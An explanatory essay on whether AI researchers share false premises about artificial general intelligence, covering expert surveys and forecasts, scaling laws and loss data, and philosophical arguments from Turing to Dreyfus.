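# Whether AI experts are wrong about artificial general intelligence, and how to judge the claim that a whole field rests on false premises

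## What AI researchers agree on, and what it would mean for them to be wrong

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Several of the world's largest companies are spending heavily to build one, and a few of their executives think they already have. Some critics think the whole effort rests on a mistake about what intelligence is. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, began making that argument in the 1960s, and Peter Denning, a computer scientist, has made a version of it recently. When told that most experts disagree with them, the critics reply that AI experts all learned the same assumptions, so their agreement proves little. Whether that reply works depends on which assumptions the experts share, and they share fewer than either side tends to suppose.

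Almost all recent progress in AI has come from neural networks. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Programmers don't choose these weights themselves, but use an algorithm to set them during training. The network makes a guess about an example, and the algorithm measures how wrong the guess was and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved it. After an enormous number of rounds, the network can do things that nobody knows how to write down as rules. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learned to predict text in this way. Companies usually train it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools, and the result is a product like ChatGPT or Claude.

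Scaling means using a bigger network, more data and more computing power while leaving the method much the same. Researchers use benchmarks to check whether scaling is working. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics questions with known answers. Every system gets the same questions, so anyone can compare the scores.

### Three premises and a date

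People who attack "the AI consensus" often mean several beliefs at once. The *computational premise* is that a digital computer can carry out whatever process produces human intelligence. This can be true even if brains look nothing like computers, as long as some program can do the same job. The *scaling premise* is that training neural networks with more data and computing power is the main route to AGI. The *behavioural premise* is that one can judge a system's intelligence by how well it performs tasks. Anyone who treats a benchmark score as a measure of intelligence relies on this premise.

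A predicted date for AGI is a forecast, not a premise. It depends on the premises and on guesses about money, chips, electricity and luck.

A person can reject one of these beliefs without rejecting the others. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP in early 2025 that scaling up LLMs would not by itself produce human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. LeCun has spent his career building neural networks and thinks that machines can reach human-level AI by another route. A philosopher who thinks that understanding needs a living body rejects the computational premise but may have no opinion about scaling. Some journalists confuse the premises. *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?* (Ticong, 2025) appeared under a headline stating that 76% of AI researchers consider AGI an unrealistic goal, but the researchers had answered a question about scaling.

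### What a false premise would do

Suppose an expert starts from sound premises but gets the date of AGI wrong because she overestimated how fast chip factories can grow. The mistake is her own. A colleague who knows more about chips may catch it, or may make a different mistake in the opposite direction, so across a few hundred experts much of this kind of error is corrected or cancels out.

A false premise misleads everyone who relies on it in the same way. If a team of surveyors all use steel tapes that one factory made one per cent too short, they will all report a plot of land as one per cent longer than it is, even if they measure carefully and check each other's figures. Hiring more surveyors who use the same tapes would make the wrong figure seem more reliable without correcting it.

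Critics like Dreyfus think AI researchers are in the surveyors' position. That is a real danger only where daily work never tests the premise, and the three premises differ a lot in how much they are tested. Every new model is an expensive test of the scaling premise, and a run of disappointing models would be hard to hide. The computational premise gets no such test, because a researcher who believes it will blame a failed project on the particular program and try another. The behavioural premise is the least exposed to testing, since researchers measure their progress with tests that assume it.

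A false premise also doesn't guarantee a false conclusion. If scaling doesn't lead to AGI, another method still might, possibly on the date that believers in scaling predicted. But they would have lost their reason for the prediction, and so would anyone who had relied on their agreement.

### Whether a machine could do it at all

The big surveys of AI researchers have no question about whether intelligence is computation, so the evidence on that premise is indirect. The closest to a direct answer is a small online poll of 103 researchers, run by the news site Cybernews from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 3.9% of them, or four people, thought AGI impossible.

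The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and economists. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The remaining 20% includes the chance that war, bans or economic collapse will prevent it, as well as the chance that AGI can't be built.

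Even researchers who think that intelligence grows out of having a body see no fundamental barrier to human-level AI. The AAAI (2025) report on the future of AI research, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's long-standing professional society, devotes a chapter to embodiment. The chapter treats the coupling of a body with a real environment as essential to real intelligence in agents that act in the world, but concludes that there seem to be no "intrinsic obstacles" to building embodied agents that perform at human level or beyond.

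None of these answers quite amounts to endorsing the computational premise. The respondents were judging whether a machine could match what people do, and someone might say yes while doubting that the machine would do it the way people do, or that it would understand anything. Still, the critics are being fair about what the field believes, since very few AI researchers seem to think that AGI is impossible.

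### Scaling and the AAAI survey

In 2025, at least, critics were mostly wrong about the field's views on scaling. A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote the AAAI report between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, and it came out that March. *Report on the future of AI research* (Smith, 2025) lists its 17 chapters. AAAI also surveyed its wider community and received 475 responses. Of the respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe.

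One question concerned the prospect that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. As Brookings relates, 76% called this "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

"Current AI approaches" covers more than LLMs, so Brookings narrows the question when it describes the doubt as being about systems that predict the next word. "Unlikely" is also vague. One respondent may have meant a 5% chance and another a 30% chance, and a 30% chance that the present method leads to AGI would be very significant.

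It is unclear how many people the 76% is based on. Brookings and TechSpot both report it as a share of all 475 respondents, but respondents chose which themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% (roughly 260 people) answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% (roughly 150) answered those on embodied AI. If the AGI questions worked the same way, the 76% is a share of a smaller group who chose the subject because it interested them. AAAI warned readers about this bias in its chapter on embodied AI.

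AAAI's membership also leans toward older methods, since the society has long been a home for people who work on logic, planning and search, which now get less attention because of LLMs. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would need to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit symbols and rules, as a theorem-proving program does. So many of the doubters had a rival method in mind, and some had built their careers on it. That is a reason to give the 76% a little less weight but not to ignore it, since people in the laboratories have built their careers on the opposite answer.

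The respondents also took AGI seriously enough to care who would own it. According to TechSpot, 77% prioritized an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly, 82% wanted AGI to be publicly owned even if a private company builds it, and 70% opposed a halt to research.

So a critic who says that scaling won't lead to AGI was agreeing, in 2025, with most of the researchers AAAI had surveyed. Most of the academics among them must have shared this view if the people who answered the AGI question had the same mix of affiliations as the whole sample. Even if every non-academic was a doubter, nearly two-thirds of the academics must have been doubters too for the total to reach 76%. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is perhaps the best-known opponent of scaling, argues that scaling laws are only observed regularities which may stop holding, as R&D World's *OpenAI says 70%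 to AGI* (2026) recounts. Most of those surveyed agreed with him on the one point that scaling won't lead to AGI, although the press tends to cast him as a lone contrarian.

The opposite view is held mainly in the laboratories, more strongly by some than by others. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for building AGI out of systems of cooperating agents, quotes the strong form from a 2022 DeepMind paper, which holds that scaling data, computing power and network size is enough to get a broadly capable agent. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind, was more guarded in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported him saying that AGI may need "one or two more breakthroughs", and he named learning from a few examples, learning continuously and better long-term memory among the gaps. He did not claim that scaling alone would be enough, but his view is also far from the claim that the field has taken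 a wrong turn.

### Whether performance is the right measure

These surveys can't show what the field thinks of the disputed behavioural premise, because their questions presuppose it. The Forecasting Research Institute told its panel to count a system as AGI if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A panelist who thinks performance is the wrong test can't express that by naming a year. The critics' worry about shared assumptions therefore has some force here.

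When AAAI asked what a process must have to count as reasoning, 72.5% of respondents chose the ability to provide explanations, 56.9% chose working through several steps, and only 37.4% chose guaranteed correctness. Working through several steps is part of how a system reaches its answer, so a test that scores only the answer won't reveal it. A fair number of AI researchers therefore seem to care about what happens inside a system, at least when asked about reasoning.

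### When they expect it

The longest-running series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the fourth round, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Its main question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues make the forecast conditional on science continuing without major disruption.

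| Who answered | When | What they were dating | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Every occupation open to automation | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |

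Superforecasters are people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Most of them are not AI researchers, so they are less likely to have absorbed the field's habits of thought. That makes the closeness of their forecasts to the experts' somewhat informative, though they do read the same experts.

The two AI Impacts dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every job, yet the researchers put the two dates 56 years apart. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the survey's own team found it unclear why the gap is so large. The most likely explanation is that many respondents have no settled forecast and their answers depend on how the question is phrased. The forecasts are also hard to reconcile across surveys, because the LEAP experts gave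 the later date even though the LEAP definition leaves out physical work and should be easier to satisfy than the AI Impacts one.

The LEAP figure of 2050 is also less bullish than headlines suggest. It is the date by which experts see a 50% chance of AGI, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance. Together these imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and an even chance by the late 2050s, though this estimate is rough because the medians come from separate questions. The forecast is also wide, with its middle half running from 2039 to 2065. And the panel was predicting when more than half of LEAP's members will agree, in a vote, that AGI exists.

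The low response rate is another weakness. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% replied. Portfolio adds that staff of the leading laboratories are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts found its names. A more basic problem, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, is that nobody has a track record at predicting AGI, so nobody knows whose forecasts to trust. Forecasts of lesser milestones are a better guide, because some of them can now be checked.

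### Laboratories, universities and the public

The heads of the leading AI companies expect AGI far sooner than the median expert in these surveys. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the first LEAP results, reports that industry leaders predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told an interviewer that the field was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI. By September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Brockman was saying "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term's meaning has shifted since it spread beyond technical papers.

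Not all of this is salesmanship by executives. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Coxon objected to the companies' approach to safety, but took it for granted that they might succeed.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading people at frontier companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than those at companies that AI would set off explosive growth by improving itself. The group is too small to measure the difference precisely, and the two sides didn't disagree about everything, since 20 of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent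 risks.

Some academic caution is a professional convention. The field went through several "winters", when its reputation fell after it had promised too much, and AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety describes how researchers learned from them to avoid speculating about the future. An academic looking back in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) gives much the same account. A professor's reluctance to name an early date may therefore come as much from the memory of past embarrassment as from a judgement about neural networks.

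The general public expects slower AI progress than experts or superforecasters do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median member of the public said 2037, the median expert 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. The public is also less optimistic than the experts, with 42% expecting AI to have a good effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

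### How opinion has moved

Expert forecasts of AGI have mostly moved earlier. In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for machines that beat people at every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, and it has since moved to 2042. The biggest jump followed the release of ChatGPT. On the LEAP panel, where the same people answered twice, the change between summer 2025 and spring 2026 was smaller. Panelists rated how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which electricity scores 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's barely changed.

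Nobody seems to have repeated AAAI's question about scaling. The closest substitute is the Cybernews poll of October 2026, in which 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% that current methods are enough, and 26.2% that they might be. The 52.4% isn't directly comparable with AAAI's earlier 76%, because Cybernews asked what AGI requires, while AAAI asked how likely scaling was to succeed. The samples also differ, with only 21.4% of the Cybernews respondents in North America. With 103 respondents, chance alone could shift the Cybernews figure by ten points either way. Researchers have probably become less sceptical, but it is unclear by how much.

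The meaning of "current approaches" has also changed. In early 2025 the phrase suggested bigger LLMs. Today's systems add much more training by trial and error, along with tools and teams of agents, and a doubter from 2025 could fairly say that this is no longer just scaling. Someone who favours scaling could reply that it is all still neural networks and more computing power. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, written in November 2026, concedes that some approaches have worked much better than one might have expected, and says that so many capabilities already exist that little speculation is needed.

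Of the 103 researchers who answered Cybernews, 23 said that AGI already exists and another 45 expected it within five years. Since 54 said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough, at least 19 must believe both that AGI is already here or at most five years off and that current methods won't get there without a discovery nobody has made yet.

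## The case that the main premises are sound

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of general-purpose computers in the 1930s, defended the computational premise before the field of AI had a name. He considered the question of whether machines can think too vague to be worth discussing, so his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* replaces it with a game, now called the Turing Test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which. The machine does well if judges often guess wrong.

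Turing considered only digital computers because he had proved in 1936 that a single machine, with the right program, can do the work of any other machine that computes in fixed steps. So nobody needs to ask which of the possible machines might be good at the imitation game. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) quotes the passage in which Turing reduces the matter to whether a particular computer with an appropriate program could play its part satisfactorily.

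The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a program exists, and Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive argument that it does. Much of the paper answers objections instead. One is that a machine that writes a sonnet isn't thinking unless it also feels something. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that another person thinks, since one would have to be that person to find out. In practice people judge each other's minds by what they say and do. An oral examiner, for instance, asks questions to find out whether a student understands the subject or has only learnt it by rote.

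Another objection was that the nervous system isn't a digital machine. Turing agreed, but thought a judge couldn't exploit the difference. He compared the brain to an analogue calculating machine, which might give a slightly different value for pi each time. A digital computer can imitate that by picking at random among numbers close to 3.14, with suitable odds for each.

### Brains and the programs that might simulate them

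Turing's argument concerns what a machine could do. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam and others added an account of what a mind is, called functionalism. It holds that something is a mind because of what its parts do, whatever they are made of. To a functionalist, pain is the state that bodily damage causes and that in turn causes distress and attempts to get away. Neurons can play that role in people, and something else might play it in an octopus or a machine.

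A thought experiment makes the view more persuasive. Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron in a woman's brain with a chip that responds to every incoming signal exactly as the neuron did. The other neurons still receive the same signals, so she talks and reasons as before. The surgeon then replaces the remaining neurons one by one in the same way. Once they have all been replaced, she can still talk and reason. In the 1990s, the philosopher David Chalmers used a similar case to argue that her conscious experience would survive too. That claim is more contentious, and the computational premise doesn't depend on it.

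The premise holds only if the chips are possible. A functionalist could believe that neurons do something no digital computer can do. The simulation argument is meant to rule this out. Brains are physical, physical processes follow laws, and a universal computer can calculate what those laws imply to any desired precision. So some program can simulate a brain, and the simulated brain's speech would solve the same problems as the original's.

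Mathematicians have proved only part of this:

- **Theorem.** A universal machine can run any program that any Turing machine can run. (A Turing machine is Turing's mathematical model of a computer.)
- **Thesis.** A Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a person could follow step by step with pencil and paper. Nobody can prove this Church–Turing thesis, because "a procedure that a person could follow" isn't a mathematical term. But the serious attempts to make it precise in the 1930s all picked out the same procedures, and almost everyone accepts it.
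- **Conjecture.** A computer can simulate every physical process to any desired accuracy. The physicist David Deutsch stated a version of this in 1985.

The simulation argument depends on the conjecture, and people sometimes defend it by citing the theorem, which has no bearing on brains. But the conjecture has other good support. Physicists routinely simulate the known laws, including quantum mechanics, although the computation required rises steeply with the size of the system. The best-known mathematical result against the conjecture dates from 1981, when Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that a wave can start from computable conditions and reach a state that no computer can calculate. However, their starting conditions are unnaturally rough, and a warm, noisy brain would probably blur such fine distinctions.

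Rapaport puts the burden of proof on the doubters. He argues that many aspects of cognition have turned out to be computable, and that nobody has given a generally accepted argument that some essential aspect isn't. He allows that conscious experience might be an exception. This seems a fair account of the debate, but it isn't a proof, because a process could be uncomputable even if nobody has shown that it is.

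### Measuring intelligence by results

The behavioural premise needs stronger support than a casual imitation game. Rapaport points out that there is no single Turing Test. A system can satisfy an ordinary user in a friendly chat and still fail when an expert probes it, so he thinks it is better to ask whether it keeps passing many such tests with many judges.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already taken that idea to its limit in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had collected some 70 definitions of intelligence, and they took the common thread to be an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. As a formula:

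Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The agent, π, is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a rule that responds to each action with a new observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Σ means adding up the results for all the environments, and Υ(π) is the agent's final score.

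The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that takes a 10-bit program to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes a 20-bit program about one in a million. A program that plays perfect chess and fails at everything else scores almost nothing, because the rules of chess take a long program and many environments are simpler. Only an agent that copes with all sorts of unfamiliar situations can score well. The formula includes nothing about what happens inside the agent, which makes it the purest form of the behavioural premise.

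Nobody can compute the score. The sum has infinitely many terms, but the bigger obstacle is K(μ). Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever without producing anything, and Turing's 1936 paper implies that no general method can identify all the ones that do. A researcher can keep finding shorter programs but can't in general know whether the latest is the shortest. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness made a rough version that can be computed, which tests agents on a random sample of short programs.

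Another problem, which no approximation will fix, is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, but if that number is 100, a weight can change by a factor of 2^100. Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the choice of language can make the ranking of agents entirely subjective. A defender can reasonably answer that some languages are much more natural than others, but then the measure relies on human judgement about which environments matter, as ordinary benchmarks do.

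### The bitter lesson and the scaling laws

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), wrote the classic defence of scaling in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues from the history of the field, in which researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept building their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but progress levelled off, and cruder methods that could use far more computing power overtook those programs. The cruder methods were massive search in chess, and statistical learning from large amounts of data in speech and vision.

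The explanation is that computing power gets cheaper every year, while a researcher's knowledge of chess grows much more slowly. Learning also spares researchers from putting their knowledge into words, which matters for tacit knowledge, the kind people use but can't state. Sutton's lesson was about general methods that make good use of computing power, not specifically about LLMs, which he has since criticised. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) supports him, estimating that better algorithms contributed a lot to progress in language modelling but that growth in computing power contributed even more.

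Scaling laws turn this history into something one can calculate. The quantity they predict is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Text reaches a model in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known law in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

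loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The constant E (unrelated to Legg and Hutter's E) is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, because text itself is unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. From more than 400 training runs, Hoffmann's team estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

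Those coefficients describe the methods and data of 2022 and are now out of date, but they show how the law works. DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99, so most of the avoidable loss came from too little data. The team then used about the same computing power to train Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion weights but learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, and it did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

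If Chinchilla had been ten times bigger and trained on ten times the data, using about a hundred times the computation, its predicted loss would have fallen from 1.94 to 1.81. That would have halved the avoidable part of the loss. Even this extrapolation calls for caution, because Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the team's data in 2024 and got a floor of 1.82, above the 1.81 that the original formula gives for the larger model. Still, Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, counts scaling laws among the few results in the study of neural networks that let researchers predict well beyond what they have tried, since the laws have held over many orders of magnitude.

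### The loss data of 2026

AI companies rarely publish the loss of their own models. In November 2026 OpenAI did so, in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI measured it on some of the company's own code, which it had held back from training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. The latest models are below 0.8, and one that began solving open problems in mathematics is at about 0.76. (Nobody should compare these numbers with Chinchilla's 1.94, which comes from different text.)

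*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen about seven times faster since, by about 0.156 a year. A scaling law with fixed coefficients gives diminishing returns, so steady growth in size alone cannot explain the acceleration.

The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. So the people who announced in late 2024 that scaling had stalled had noticed a real slowdown, at least at OpenAI, but they were wrong to suggest that scaling was over. In October 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* set out the case that the stall was temporary, because companies had run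 short of chips and had found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. One more pretraining run on the old trend would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and less to AI doing the research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gives a more modest explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused computing power all at once. The figures fit this fairly well. The whole fall from 0.99 to 0.76 averaged roughly 0.06 a year over about four years, and about a third of it came in the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, before the stall. If gw is right, 2026 was partly a year of catching up, and the rate since February is a poor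 guide to 2027.

The steep fall might also be partly an artefact of measurement. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this worry and that OpenAI concedes it held back only a small amount of data. A change to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may also be a problem, but OpenAI made that change in 2024, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so it can't explain a bend in 2026. Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, well below GPT-4. This second company's result makes it less likely that the improvement comes from a quirk of OpenAI's training, though any flaw in the test data would affect both results.

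After pretraining, models go through a second stage of training, reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss doesn't depend on this stage. He published his company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the figures he used to show how far loss and ability can diverge. The capability score combines many benchmarks.

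| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on capability, although their loss is almost the same. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four models but ranked third on capability. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and many took far fewer. Transformer reports that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations for its pretraining if the old trend had continued.

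All this is evidence against the idea that making the same model bigger is enough. But reinforcement learning is the sort of general method Sutton had in mind, so the broader scaling premise remains well supported as of 2026.

### Objections and replies

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle objected to the simulation argument that a simulated brain needn't think, just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. The usual reply is that this depends on what is simulated. A simulated calculator really does add, because adding consists in getting from the right inputs to the right outputs by suitable steps. Thinking is like adding if functionalism is true, but may be more like rain if it is false, and the simulation argument can't settle which it resembles. The objection hardly matters for AGI as most surveys define it, since a simulated engineer who designs a working bridge has done the task.

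In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block objected to judging intelligence by behaviour. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation in a huge table and looks up its answers. It behaves flawlessly but seems to have no intelligence. Defenders of judging by behaviour reply that nobody could build it. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and most conversations are far longer. Anything that fits inside a real computer and still copes with new questions must therefore be doing something cleverer than looking up answers. This reply works against Block's table, but it is weaker against a system that has memorised a good part of one particular test.

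Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but people care about its abilities. OpenAI acknowledges that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss. But it says every large improvement in prediction has brought new ones, from coherent paragraphs in GPT-2 to fluent conversation in GPT-3.5 and now original mathematics. thezvi answers that many things were improving over the same years, so the correlation doesn't show that lower loss caused the jump in mathematics. That seems right. The scaling premise has a good record, but it doesn't predict which abilities will come next or whether any will stay out of reach.

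The lack of such an account is part of a wider problem. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that AI has achieved extraordinary things without the theory a mature science would have. Nobody can predict when a neural network will work on an unfamiliar case, whereas physicists can predict a rocket's path before launch. Without such a theory, AI researchers build systems, test them and keep what works. A critic could reasonably ask how people who can't explain their successes can be confident about where those successes lead.

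One reply is that medicine also gets reliable results from mechanisms it only partly understands. A better one is that some premises need a theory more than others. When a program proves a new theorem, it shows that digital computers can do so, even if nobody knows how the program did it. Each such success leaves one fewer ability that might be beyond computation. These successes support the scaling premise much less, because it is a claim about systems that don't exist yet, and one would want a theory to predict those.

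## The case that intelligence is not computation

Hubert Dreyfus began the modern attack on the computational premise in 1965 with *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He expanded it into a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, which criticized the most admired AI programs in detail. AI programs then consisted mostly of facts and rules that programmers had written by hand. One that Dreyfus criticized was Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, which solved algebra problems worded in English. It split each sentence at words like "times" and "equals" and turned the pieces into equations. It treated the phrase "the number of times I went to the movies" as "the number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies".

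Bobrow and his colleague Marvin Minsky saw such failures as technical problems that bigger computers and more rules would solve. Dreyfus thought they could be so confident only because they took four things for granted:

- The *biological* assumption is that the brain handles information in separate steps, using something like on/off switches.
- The *psychological* assumption is that the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information.
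- The *epistemological* assumption is that all knowledge can be formalized, that is, expressed as logical relations that a computer can process.
- The *ontological* assumption is that the world consists of facts that are independent of one another and of any situation.

Dreyfus was right that the brain isn't simply digital. The biological assumption seems plausible because a neuron either fires or doesn't, but if the rate of firing carries the message, the brain works with a continuous quantity, as an analogue device does. This does little to weaken the computational premise, for the reason Turing gave in 1950.

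Dreyfus objected to the psychological assumption by pointing out that a rule can describe how something behaves even if the thing doesn't apply the rule. Differential equations describe how planets move, but planets don't solve them. Similarly, a cyclist who starts to fall steers into a curve, and physicists can state how sharp the curve must be. For the same lean, it must be a quarter as sharp at double the speed. Cyclists don't consciously apply this rule, and Dreyfus saw no reason to think they apply it unconsciously.

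An AI researcher could reply that it doesn't matter how people do it, so long as some set of rules reproduces what they do. This is the epistemological assumption, and Dreyfus thought it harder to refute. His main argument against it, which he took from Ludwig Wittgenstein, is that rules need further rules for applying them. Suppose someone talking about promising young authors says "the idea is in the pen". A program with rules about which objects fit into playpens, pigpens and fountain pens can't interpret this. A programmer can add a rule for the new use, but the program then needs another rule to recognize when that one applies, and so on. People escape the regress because their situation makes one reading obvious. Dreyfus argued that a computer isn't in a situation, so it has to start from facts that mean the same thing everywhere. He doubted that such facts exist, and therefore rejected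 the ontological assumption too.

### Whether Dreyfus's argument reaches neural networks

This is a strong argument against trying to write down everything a machine needs to know, but a much weaker one against computers in general. Every program follows rules, but the rules don't have to be about the subject. When an LLM processes "the idea is in the pen", it follows rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not rules about pens or authors. Training has set the weights so that the surrounding words affect how the network treats "pen". Current LLMs can easily explain the remark.

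Dreyfus drew much the same distinction. He accepted that human bodies presumably obey physical laws, and that a digital computer could in principle simulate a nervous system by solving the equations. But he said that such a computer would be processing information about chemistry, not the information that the brain processes, so its success wouldn't support Minsky's belief that the mind itself works by logical operations. This is a fair reply to Minsky, but the computational premise requires only that such a simulation be possible in principle, which Dreyfus accepted.

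He did suggest that the simulation might be physically impossible, citing the physicist Hans Bremermann's estimate that no computer can process more than about 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram of its mass. But this limit leaves room to simulate every atom in a brain. A brain contains roughly 10^26 atoms. Updating each of them 10^15 times a second would take 10^41 updates per second, and at a million bits per update that comes to 10^47 bits per second, which is within the limit for a one-gram computer. (A full quantum simulation would need far more.) No real computer comes anywhere near this rate, but Bremermann's limit isn't the reason.

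Dreyfus said little about neural networks in 1972. He dismissed the people still working on them, saying they had produced no interesting results. But he also remarked that a program simulating a network is "in no sense a heuristic program" (a program that works by rules of thumb). He allowed that a network might conceivably recognize melodies.

By 1988 neural networks were back in fashion, and Dreyfus and his brother Stuart treated them as a serious alternative in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. Their new objection concerned generalization. To generalize from examples, a network must treat new cases as the same type as old ones, but any two things are alike in countless ways. A network trained only on cows in fields may rely partly on the grass to identify a cow. The brothers suspected that a network would generalize as people do only if it had human needs and emotions and something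 like a human body.
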